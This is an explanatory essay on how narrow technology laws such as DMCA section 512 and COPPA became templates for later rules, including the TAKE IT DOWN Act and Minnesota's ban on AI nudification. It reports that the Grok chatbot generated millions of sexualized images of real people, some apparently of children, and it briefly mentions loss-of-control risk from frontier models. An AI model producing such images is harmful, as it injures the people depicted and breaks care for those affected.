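# How narrow, harm-specific technology laws became templates for later general regulation

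## What it means for a narrow law to become a template

Legislatures tend to regulate a new technology one problem at a time. They pass a statute about copied songs, children's data, or stolen payroll records, and each statute needs an enforcement procedure that establishes who can complain, who must respond, and who can punish violations. Years later, when lawmakers set out to regulate the technology as a whole, they often reuse those procedures.

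A procedure can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen retell an example from Alan Jacobs's work on Social Security, the US public pension. President Franklin Roosevelt chose to finance the program through contributions because he wanted to stop politicians from expanding it recklessly under populist pressure. That pressure faded, but decades later the same rules protected the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it, which nobody had planned.

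### Terms, and the five parts of an enforcement model

A harm-specific law is a statute that deals with one harm, such as copyright infringement or identity theft. A general regime, such as the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, covers a whole technology or activity across many harms. A template is a procedure, definition or penalty structure from one law that lawmakers reuse in later ones.

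Privacy lawyers draw a similar line between "sectoral" and "omnibus" laws. *Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) gives the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 as an example of a sectoral law. The act restricts what video rental businesses may disclose about their customers, and very little else. But Congress defined those businesses broadly enough that the act easily extended to DVDs.

The first laws on a technology are narrow partly because nobody can yet see its full scope. Benkler points out in *Net Regulation* that the internet did not exist as a medium for society at large before the 1990s, and that the laws of the early 1990s addressed specific problems with closed computer networks. Benkler searched Congress's bills for the word "internet" and a handful of related terms and found 15 bills in the Congress of 1989–90, against 348 in 1999 alone. Of the 761 bills in the whole period,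 62 passed. The count is crude, since it gives a bill about publishing boxers' ratings online the same weight as the Telecommunications Act, but it shows how late general interest arrived.

An enforcement model consists of the five parts of a law that determine what triggers action, who must act, who can punish and how.

| Part | What it settles | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that sets the law in motion | A complaint, a data leak, a product launch |
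| First mover | Who has to act before anything else happens | The injured person, the company, a regulator |
| Enforcer | Who can proceed against a violator | A public authority, a private plaintiff, both |
| Sanction | What the violator loses | Money, a legal protection, access to the market |
| Remedy | What the injured person or the public gets | Removal of material, compensation, a warning |

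For instance, the copyright owner starts the takedown procedure in the DMCA, the US copyright statute of 1998. Two recurring American enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, who can sue companies on behalf of residents. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for either to act.

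Lawmakers rarely copy a model law whole. In 2002, California passed the first breach notification law, which required companies to tell people when their personal data had been exposed. Schwartz reports that by early 2009 another forty-four states had similar statutes, but they differed on how serious an incident must be before a company has to notify people.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later departures from them harder or less likely. People also use the phrase loosely, to mean only that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, limits it to processes with increasing returns, where each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because the benefits of staying on the path grow relative to those of the alternatives.

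Pierson illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, repeating this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three; after two reds it is three in four. The final mix could be almost anything, but it settles down within any one run. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw shifts the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Early draws, which are largely luck, therefore affect the final mix far more than late ones. Laws do not vary continuously as the mix of balls does, and Pierson concedes in a footnote that models with only two possible end points are probably closer to social life.

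Pierson, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, lists four conditions that produce increasing returns, and each could arise in law. Suppose a statute requires websites to answer complaints about one kind of illegal material. Once the sites have paid for forms, software and staff, they can handle a second kind of complaint at little extra cost (large set-up costs). Their lawyers and the regulator's lawyers get better at running the system (learning effects). If other states adopt matching rules, a company can run one process everywhere (coordination effects). Once companies expect the next law to follow the same pattern, they start building for it, which gives lawmakers a reason to choose that pattern (adaptive expectations).

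Pierson thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. A firm with a poor product loses customers to a rival, but a poor statute usually has no rival in its own territory, and its results are hard to measure. Politicians also face the political consequences of a change now, while the benefits come under their successors. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to address Social Security's long-term finances, and Stockman saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make statutes hard to reverse because they expect their opponents to govern some day. Governments can counter these pressures by ordering everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did with the metric system. Pierson regards that as a modest case because switching was fairly easy and the difficulty lay in getting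 everyone to move together.

Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, where a choice persists although a better one is known and available. Its best-known critics are the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), who in *Path Dependence* sort the claims into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it, and changing it now would not be worthwhile. In the third, people fail to make a feasible improvement, and the two economists argue that only this counts as inefficiency. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly inferior to a rival layout from the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis find no empirical support for such claims in private markets, but they write that less is known outside markets.

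Pierson and his critics disagree less than they seem to, but the remaining disagreement matters for legislation. Pierson argues that high switching costs make a path hard to leave. But if switching would cost more than it gains, staying is sensible and there is no lock-in in the strict sense. To demonstrate lock-in, one has to find an alternative that was worth the cost of switching, including administration, and explain why nobody adopted it. Politicians' short horizons are one such explanation. Pierson replies that even an unavoidable mistake matters to anyone who wants to know why a society developed as it did.

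Courts add another mechanism through stare decisis, the doctrine that they follow earlier decisions. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, describes it as explicitly path-dependent. Each decision makes a similar one more likely next time. Legal doctrine evolves in bursts constrained by its own history, and the order in which courts decide cases can affect the result. Hathaway would have judges relax stare decisis where these drawbacks are especially serious. *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests that precedent may also discourage judges from even noticing changed conditions, since a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less to justify.

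No such doctrine binds a legislature, which can copy an old statute or ignore it. Hathaway's argument applies to statutes indirectly, through the decisions that accumulate around familiar wording. The influence of those decisions will vary. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the room for change depends heavily on how "embedded" an approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it.

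Old rules also change a good deal without anyone repealing them. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways:

- Displacement: lawmakers remove the old rules and bring in new ones.
- Layering: they attach new rules to the old. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary ones alongside.
- Drift: the rules stay as they are while the world around them moves.
- Conversion: people put an unchanged rule to a new use.

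In their account, which of these happens depends on how easily defenders of the old rule can block change and how much discretion its enforcers have. Where defenders can easily block change, low discretion favours layering and high discretion favours drift. Where they can't, low discretion leads to displacement and high discretion to conversion. Discretion can greatly extend a rule's reach. In 1964, as part of a compromise, Congress deliberately made the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the statute broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

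Layering and conversion matter most for technology law. A legislature that adds a new category of material to an existing takedown system is layering. An agency that applies an old consumer protection statute to a new kind of software is converting it. In both cases the narrow law itself becomes more general, without anyone having to write a general law.

### Why American privacy law is sectoral and European law general

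Privacy is a good test of the theory because the United States and Europe faced the same choice in the 1970s. On May 1, 1974, Senator Samuel Ervin introduced S. 3418, a bill that covered federal agencies, state and local governments, and any other organization with an information system containing personal data. It was strict even by later European standards. Without the person's consent, it would have allowed data to go abroad only to places with equivalent protection, while the EU's 1995 directive required only "adequate" protection.

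Congress quickly cut the bill down to the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies only to federal agencies. According to Schwartz's account of the legislative record, it did so because senators doubted that private companies threatened privacy much outside credit reporting, and believed they had dealt with credit reporting in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The narrow law therefore helped prevent a general one. Later American statutes each covered one sector, such as school records, bank records or video rentals.

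The German state of Hesse enacted the world's first comprehensive data protection statute on September 30, 1970, covering its own state and local government. Other German states followed, and in 1977 a federal act extended the approach to private companies. Luck also played a part in Europe. Abraham Newman, whose research Schwartz draws on, found that French industry put up little resistance partly because the state had already nationalized many of the companies affected. National data protection commissioners then worked to have their own laws what Newman calls "exported upward regionally", which led to the 1995 directive. The directive allowed member states to comply through a set of sectoral laws, but all of them chose a general statute, which is unsurprising because they had only three years to comply. Even so, only four met the deadline.

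Schwartz explains the split between Europe and the United States by initial choices followed by path dependency, and by the usefulness of general laws to a union of states that wants to harmonize. The second explanation is only partly about path dependence. A single statute per country made it far easier to judge whether protection in one matched protection in another, so Europeans had a practical reason to keep the general form whatever their history. Federalism does not explain the split, since Germany is federal, as is Canada, which passed a general law for private companies in 2000. Schwartz also doubts that culture explains it, though James Whitman has argued at length that culture matters. The American case is better evidence for path dependence, but even there the record shows caution in 1974 more clearly than it shows that this caution constrained anyone later.

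### How a procedure travels

Most plainly, a narrow law becomes a template when drafters under time pressure copy its wording because it has already passed a vote. The people who bring them this wording often work in several states at once. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) lists elected officials, bureaucrats, activists and members of the business community.

A narrow law can also become a template through the compliance systems built for it, because a company that has built a system for one law has good reason to want the next law to accept it. Schwartz describes a related practice, "defensive preemption", in which businesses respond to new state laws by asking Congress for a federal one. Microsoft, Google and eBay were among the companies then backing a national privacy law, and industry had signalled that it would support only a statute that overrode stronger state rules.

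Agencies also carry procedures from one law to the next, as the European commissioners did, because officials ask for powers they already know how to use. Drafters reuse old wording because courts have settled what it means, while new wording risks years of litigation. Trade agreements spread a procedure abroad and make it harder to repeal at home, since a country that has promised its partners a certain rule cannot drop it alone without breaking the promise.

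*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* studied how antismoking policies spread among the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and found four causes: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition with nearby cities, imitation of bigger cities, and coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived. If technology law spreads the same way, imitation could explain a wave of similar statutes in the first few years, but a resemblance that appears twenty years later needs another cause.

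### Three explanations of a resemblance

A new law may resemble an old one because of lock-in, or because lawmakers reused the old law's procedure because it works. The two laws may also share a cause without one copying the other, for example if both respond to the same problem or draw on the same older legal tradition.

People underrate the possibility that similar laws have a common cause. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter compared two versions of a model in which governments try policies whose benefits they do not know beforehand. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other it also learns from its neighbours' experience. The versions behave so similarly that much of the accepted evidence for policies spreading could have come from governments acting independently. Braun and Gilardi (2006) make the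 same point about any run of successive adoptions. A list of dates on which states passed similar laws is therefore very weak evidence that they copied one another.

Distinctive shared wording is much better evidence of copying, as are drafters who name their model. Either makes independent invention hard to believe, but neither shows why the drafters copied. That depends on what they knew. Gilardi (2016) defines learning as a government being more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere. If lawmakers reuse a law because it worked, we would expect them to adopt it after good results and to repair the parts that failed before copying the rest. Pierson warns against assuming, without checking this, that an institution exists because it does something useful.

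Lock-in requires the most evidence. The record would have to show that a better option was known and feasible, and that lawmakers passed it over because of systems, habits or interests the earlier law had created. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison with a jurisdiction that had no such law. Lock-in looks doubtful if that jurisdiction faces the same harm and freely chooses the same procedure. If it chooses a different one and gets better results, while the first jurisdiction keeps its old procedure, the case for lock-in is strong. The explanation may also differ between parts of a single law. For example, lawmakers may have kept its trigger because it worked and its enforcer because nobody could agree on a new one.

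### Frontier risk

Frontier risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse or loss of control. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, writes about technology law in general, but the argument suggests why an inherited enforcement model might suit this risk badly. Kaminski holds that lawmakers write each law with a typical setting, or imagined scene, in mind, and that a change in how people use technology can upset the balance they struck there. In the scene behind many harm-specific laws, the victim can discover the harm, and a payment or a takedown more or less puts things right. The company stays in business, and the enforcer learns from one case for the next. A catastrophe involving a frontier model might leave no time for a complaint, and no fine would make up for it. The warning signs beforehand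 would mostly be in the developer's own test results. Enforcement might then need to begin before any harm occurs, for example when a model reaches a dangerous level of skill at designing pathogens, and be started by someone with access to the model before its release. How far the older enforcement models fall short depends on which of the five parts one looks at, and on how much developers would do to prevent a disaster without any law.

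## Copyright takedown, from the DMCA to AI-made intimate images

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a website from damages for its users' infringements if the site removes material after a proper complaint. Lawyers call the procedure notice and takedown. Within two years the European Union had applied the idea to every kind of illegal content. In 2025 Congress used it again for intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including those made with AI.

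### How section 512 arose

In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an internet company infringed copyright when one of its subscribers did. A Clinton administration working group argued in a September 1995 White Paper that existing law already made service providers liable, and that Congress should keep that rule because providers could police their subscribers better than copyright owners could.

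Two months later a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, took a different view in the Netcom case. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, had posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, then a large access provider. The church's copyright holders sued Erlich, the bulletin board's operator and Netcom. Whyte ruled that Netcom had not itself infringed, because its computers copied all messages automatically. But the church had complained to Netcom, and Netcom had refused to act. Whyte held that a jury could still find Netcom liable for contributing to the infringement if it knew or should have known about it and could have stopped it. A complaint could therefore affect a provider's liability three years before the DMCA.

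In December 1996, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, concluded a copyright treaty that left the liability of internet companies almost entirely to national law. The United States needed legislation to join. Film studios and record companies wanted that legislation because it would outlaw tools for breaking copy protection, but telephone and internet companies would not support it without limits on their own liability. The resulting law, the DMCA, gave both sides what they had asked for, but nobody in the negotiations mainly represented the people who post material online.

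### From notice to counter-notice

A photographer who finds one of her pictures on a hobby forum can send a takedown notice to the agent the forum has registered with the Copyright Office. Under section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, she must sign the notice, identify the picture, say where the copy is, give her contact details and state her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. She must also state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury applies only to her claim that she is authorized to act for the copyright owner.

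The forum must then remove the picture "expeditiously", but the statute sets no deadline in hours. The forum does not have to decide whether she is right. It must also act without a notice if it knows about an infringement or sees facts that make one obvious, but it has no duty to look for infringements.

The user who posted the picture can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The forum passes this to the photographer and puts the picture back after 10 to 14 business days, unless she sues first. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or a counter-notice is liable for the resulting damage. The forum must also have, and reasonably implement, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

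The procedure is optional, but a forum that ignores it loses its safe harbor and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, where damages can reach $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The counter-notice puts much less pressure on a site. In Verfassungsblog's *How the DMCA Anticipated the DSA's Due Process Obligations* (2024), the legal scholars Eric Goldman and Sebastian Schwemer point out that a site need not tell the user about the complaint or honor a request to restore the material. If it does neither, it gives up only its immunity from claims by that user, which are rarely worth much. A cautious site therefore has good reason to remove material after a complaint but little reason to restore it.

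### From copyright to all illegal content

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 sorted internet companies into carriers, caches and hosts, much as section 512 does, but it protected hosts from liability for any illegal material, including defamation and hate speech as well as pirated music. Goldman and Schwemer call the DMCA the blueprint for these rules, and the wording supports their view. Under the American statute, a host must not be "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent". The directive uses the same phrase with "illegal activity" in place of "infringing activity".

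The Europeans seem to have taken the directive's wording from American copyright law and its breadth from a German law passed in 1997, a year before the DMCA. The German law covered all content and made hosts responsible for other people's content only if they knew about it and could reasonably block it. The Europeans did not adopt the DMCA's whole procedure, as the directive contains no counter-notice and leaves the details of complaints to the member states.

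Takedown stayed largely within copyright in the United States, where it was invented, because Congress had already given websites a much broader immunity for most other unlawful content in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. That immunity does not depend on removing content after a complaint, and it excludes intellectual property.

Singapore, Chile, Australia and South Korea accepted versions of the DMCA's safe harbors in trade agreements with the United States, and a side letter to the Australian agreement listed what a notice should contain. China adopted notice, takedown and counter-notice for copyright in a 2006 regulation, and its 2009 Tort Liability Law extended takedown to other civil wrongs online.

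Canada instead uses a notice-and-notice system, in force since January 2015, in which an internet provider forwards the complaint to the subscriber and records the subscriber's identity but does not remove the material. A copyright owner who wants more has to go to court. Users learn of every complaint and keep their material online in the meantime, but owners get little immediate help against persistent infringers. When the United States, Canada and Mexico renegotiated their trade agreement, Canada obtained an exception that let it keep this system, so trade pressure did not rule out an alternative to takedown, at least for a country that already had one.

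The EU went beyond takedown because rightsholders complained that removed files quickly reappeared. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube directly responsible for what users upload. A platform avoids liability only if it has made its best efforts to get a licence, block works that owners have identified in advance, and prevent removed works from being uploaded again. In practice, many platforms have to use automatic filters, although the directive also protects quotation and parody and gives users a complaint procedure with human review. Poland challenged the article as a threat to free expression, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022, partly because of those protections.

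The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 kept the directive's rule on hosts almost unchanged for illegal content in general, but added duties. A host must provide an electronic form for complaints and give users reasons when it restricts their material. All but the smallest platforms must hear appeals, and may not leave those decisions entirely to software. They must also prioritize complaints from approved expert organizations, called "trusted flaggers", and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless complaints. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society.

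This is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, but the new layer works differently from the old one. The platform must start a risk assessment itself, based on the design of its service, before anyone has complained. Users of the social network X had made sexualized images of real people with its built-in chatbot, Grok. In January 2026, the European Commission then opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before deploying Grok's features, a question no one could have raised through an individual takedown request.

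Goldman and Schwemer doubt that the additions will work as well as their wording suggests. They expect companies to provide appeals as cheaply as they can, and some may stop hosting users' material if appeals cost more than the users bring in. They also worry that regulators who supervise moderation across political topics will be hard to distinguish from censors, which was less of a danger when the subject was copyright.

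### How often the notices are wrong

The best-known measurements of the American system come from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They interviewed or surveyed about three dozen service providers and rightsholders and examined two sets of notices from a public archive. The notices date from 2013, so the data is old, but the results were available to later lawmakers.

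The larger set held more than 108 million removal requests from six months, nearly all of them automated and addressed to Google's web search. The researchers checked a random sample of 1,826 by hand. In 4.2% of cases the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, for instance because the software had confused two similar titles. That rate implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. Altogether 28.4% raised some clear question about validity, but this includes many problems short of a wrongful complaint, such as a notice too vague to locate the material. About 7% of requests raised a possible defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying.

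The other set covered Google's image search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses and about 70% of requests looked questionable. A single person had sent more than half of them, but even without her the questionable share was over a third. So automation was not the only cause of error, and notices that people wrote themselves were often worse than automated ones.

Neither number is a rate of wrongful removal, because the researchers judged the notices without a court's findings and Google refused some requests. Search results are also an unusual case because a search engine often has no relationship with the owner of the page it delists, and the owner may never learn of the complaint. In the interviews, smaller services in particular said they removed material they had doubts about because the possible damages were so large, and counter-notices were extremely rare.

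The legal remedy for false notices has hardly worked. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sent a counter-notice, got the video back and sued. The appeals court held that a sender must consider fair use before complaining, but that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. The case settled after eleven years.

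Copyright owners had a different complaint, that removed files kept reappearing in a game of "whack-a-mole". Many service providers called the system a success. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), which drew on tens of thousands of written responses and nine empirical papers, concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". The Office also warned against a single policy for the whole internet. By 2020, Congress had good evidence of two separate faults, one that hurt complainants and one that hurt the people they complained about.

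### What the Supreme Court did to the incentive

Companies seek a safe harbor only if they fear liability without it. The Supreme Court removed much of that fear in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026.

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts how record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers who were sharing music files. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests. Over the two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A lower court had already held that this was not a reasonable policy on repeat infringers, so Cox had no safe harbor, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

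The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the finding of liability. Seven justices held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service for that use, and that a plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that particular customers infringe is not enough. The record companies objected that, if that were so, Congress would have had no reason to create the safe harbors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, wrote that the majority had consigned the safe harbor to "obsolescence".

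That is probably right for access providers and too strong for websites that host material. Access providers store nothing, so they never had to take anything down, and their main obligation was to disconnect repeat infringers. Ochoa expects hosts to keep the procedure, because the ruling did not change other kinds of liability. A host might count as a direct infringer, or be liable because it profits from infringement it could control, and neither requires intent. Some doubt remains even for hosts, since they can now argue that they lacked intent after receiving a specific notice, as *Getting Online Copyright Right* notes. Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the ruling had weakened companies' incentives to curb infringement and that Congress might want to amend the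 law.

Here a court was able to change the effect of section 512 without changing its text because Congress had made the procedure voluntary. The DSA and the next American takedown law do not have that weakness. The DSA's duties apply whether or not a host would otherwise be liable.

### One complaint under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Victims of intimate-image abuse used copyright law long before Congress gave them their own takedown procedure. Someone who takes a nude selfie normally owns the copyright in it and can send a DMCA notice when a former partner posts it. This approach fails if somebody else took the picture, and it works poorly for AI-made fakes because the victim did not create them.

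One experiment showed that legal backing mattered. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang, Kasper and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. The test was small and covered only one platform, but both groups contained the same kind of picture, so the difference is hard to explain except by the type of complaint.

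President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, after the House passed it 409 to 2. The Act makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of someone, including realistic AI fakes, without that person's consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images, a requirement that took effect a year later.

A student who learns that a classmate has put a fake nude of her on a public forum can ask the forum to remove it. The forum must give her a plainly visible way to do this without an account. According to the National Law Review, her request needs her signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of her good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and her contact details. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the forum must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows about.

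If the forum ignores her takedown request, she can complain to the FTC, which can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but the takedown section gives her no right to sue the forum. If the forum removes the picture and the classmate posts a newly generated one, or the same one on another site, she has to file a new request. The act gives the classmate no right to learn why the image was removed or to contest the removal.

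Side by side, the two procedures are clearly related:

| | Section 512 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who complains | Copyright owner or agent | Person in the image, or someone with authority to act for that person |
| Contents of the notice | Signature, work, location, contact details, good-faith statement | Signature, location, contact details, good-faith statement |
| Perjury | Covers the claim to act for the owner | No such clause |
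| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Copies | The owner must point them out | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Telling the uploader | A condition of immunity from the uploader's claims | No duty |
| Counter-notice | Material returns in 10–14 business days unless the owner sues | None |
| False complaints | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | No penalty in the takedown section |
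| Repeat offenders | Account termination policy | No such rule |
| Status of the procedure | Optional, in return for a safe harbor | Compulsory |
| Enforcer | Copyright owner, in court | FTC |
| Good-faith removal | Generally shields the host | Shields the host |

The two statutes are most alike in what a complaint must contain. Both ask for a "physical or electronic signature", a statement of good-faith belief and information that helps the site locate the material. Congress then changed the parts that had disappointed copyright owners. It replaced a flexible deadline with a fixed one, required sites to remove some copies as well, and gave a public authority the power to enforce the duty. But it dropped most of the protections section 512 offered the person who posted the material, rather than fixing them.

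Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned before the vote that this would lead to over-removal. They argued that a small site cannot determine within 48 hours who is in a picture and whether they consented to its publication, so it will delete whatever anyone reports. People could then use reports to remove lawful pornography, satire or news photographs. Critics could point to Trump, who had told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody got treated worse online.

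The copyright figures only partly support this worry. They show that hosts tend to comply when removal is the safer choice, and this should carry over directly. They also show that many complaints are defective, but that error rate may not carry over, because copyright notices often come from software that searches for titles, while a person who reports a nude picture of herself has usually looked at it. Leaving up an image the act prohibits also does far more damage than leaving up a pirated song for another week. False complaints are most likely to harm adult performers, whose lawful work looks just like the prohibited material. No comparable study of requests under the act exists yet.

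Supporters of the omission reply that a counter-notice would hurt victims a second time, and they are right about the DMCA version. A man who had posted pictures of his former partner could fill in a form, and the host would restore the pictures within three weeks unless she filed a federal lawsuit about images she wants nobody to see. Hosts also commonly forward complaints to the user, so he might receive her contact details.

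A platform could instead keep the image offline while a trained employee reviews the uploader's objection, without revealing who complained. Appeals under the DSA do not require platforms to restore content during review, and they were in operation more than a year before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. Congress could also have kept a penalty for knowingly false requests, which would not have burdened honest victims. An argument for lock-in requires better options that were known and feasible, and these seem to qualify. But the DMCA did not prevent Congress from adopting either, since it already had a penalty and a form of appeal. The near-unanimous vote suggests a simpler explanation, that few legislators wanted to be seen defending the rights of people who upload nude pictures.

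### Enforcement so far

The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC began by sending letters to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other large companies, reminding them of their duties shortly before the deadline of May 19, 2026. The agency also opened a website for complaints and published guidance that suggests giving each request a tracking number, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

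Right after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in ordinary photographs (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026). The agency stated in its template for the letters that they were not a formal finding of a violation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the act, so no court has yet decided what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies. Half a year is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a lawsuit is little evidence of how strict the agency will be.

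The FTC's warnings to the nudify sites also show the limits of takedown. The agency objected, among other things, that the sites gave people no way to request removal. A site could fix that by adding a form and still keep producing images. The FTC could still try using its general powers against unfair business practices, but the takedown rule itself applies only once an image exists and someone has found it.

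### Laws against the tool

Minnesota regulates the software used to make the images. Its law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, bars website operators, developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and people in the images can sue for damages. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the vote as 197 to 1 and cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, including 23,000 that seemed to show children. A procedure that depends on each victim finding and reporting each image can't keep up with that volume.

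Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that its own rules already forbid nude images of people without their consent. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in July and again on September 4. He based the second ruling largely on xAI's delay of almost three months before suing, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives little indication of how the case will end.

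The constitutional objection is serious, and people who dislike xAI share it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against distributing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared such an image without consent and who knew, or should have known, that the subject expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, science and matters of public interest. Masnick considers the new ban far too broad by that standard, but thinks a law limited to AI-generated images of child abuse might have survived. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures "are not powerless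 to stop the tools" through which such images spread.

The EU has enacted its own ban by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers nudification apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Tech Jacks Solutions dates the political agreement on the amendment to May 7, 2026, the day Minnesota enacted its law, so it is unlikely that either copied the other's finished text. Minnesota's bill dates from 2025, and the outcry over Grok in January 2026 would have pressured legislators in both places, so a common cause is the better explanation.

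Both bans abandon much of the enforcement model in section 512. They apply because of what a product can do, and they require the company to act before any victim complains. But the European ban adds to the DSA's complaint system, and in the United States the TAKE IT DOWN Act remains in force whatever happens to Minnesota's law. Victims will still need takedown, since a ban doesn't remove images already in circulation and is hard to enforce against a program that someone runs on a home computer. Legislators added this second kind of rule for the same harm within about a year of the first, which suggests that the old procedure had not prevented them from trying another approach.

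In the United States, the Constitution may be the greater obstacle. A takedown rule applies to a particular image that its subject objects to, while a ban on a tool also restricts images nobody has complained about, and courts have long been suspicious of such advance restrictions on speech. If the appeals court strikes down Minnesota's law on that ground, other states may well return to takedown rules, even if they would have preferred a ban.

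## Children's privacy, from COPPA to rules for AI chatbots

President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998, a week before the DMCA. It targeted websites that collected personal information from young children without involving their parents. Earlier that year the FTC had examined 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected such information and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. The agency could already pursue sites that deceived their users, but it wanted Congress to require parental consent.

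### How COPPA works

Suppose a site with coloring games wants seven-year-olds to register with a name and an email address. COPPA covers the site as a service "directed to children", which the FTC judges from factors such as its subject matter, characters and advertising. Before collecting more than it needs to contact a parent, the site must tell the parent what it plans to collect and get "verifiable parental consent". The parent can give consent by, for example, signing a form, making a credit card payment or calling a staffed phone line. Afterwards, the parent can see the data the site holds about the child and have it deleted. The site may not demand more information than the game requires.

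A social network for the general public has these duties only if it has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13, and it has no duty to find out. The FTC can seek the same penalties as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and state attorneys general can sue, but parents cannot. Unlike the DMCA, COPPA requires the company to act without waiting for a complaint, which makes sense because a young child won't notice that a site has misused her data.

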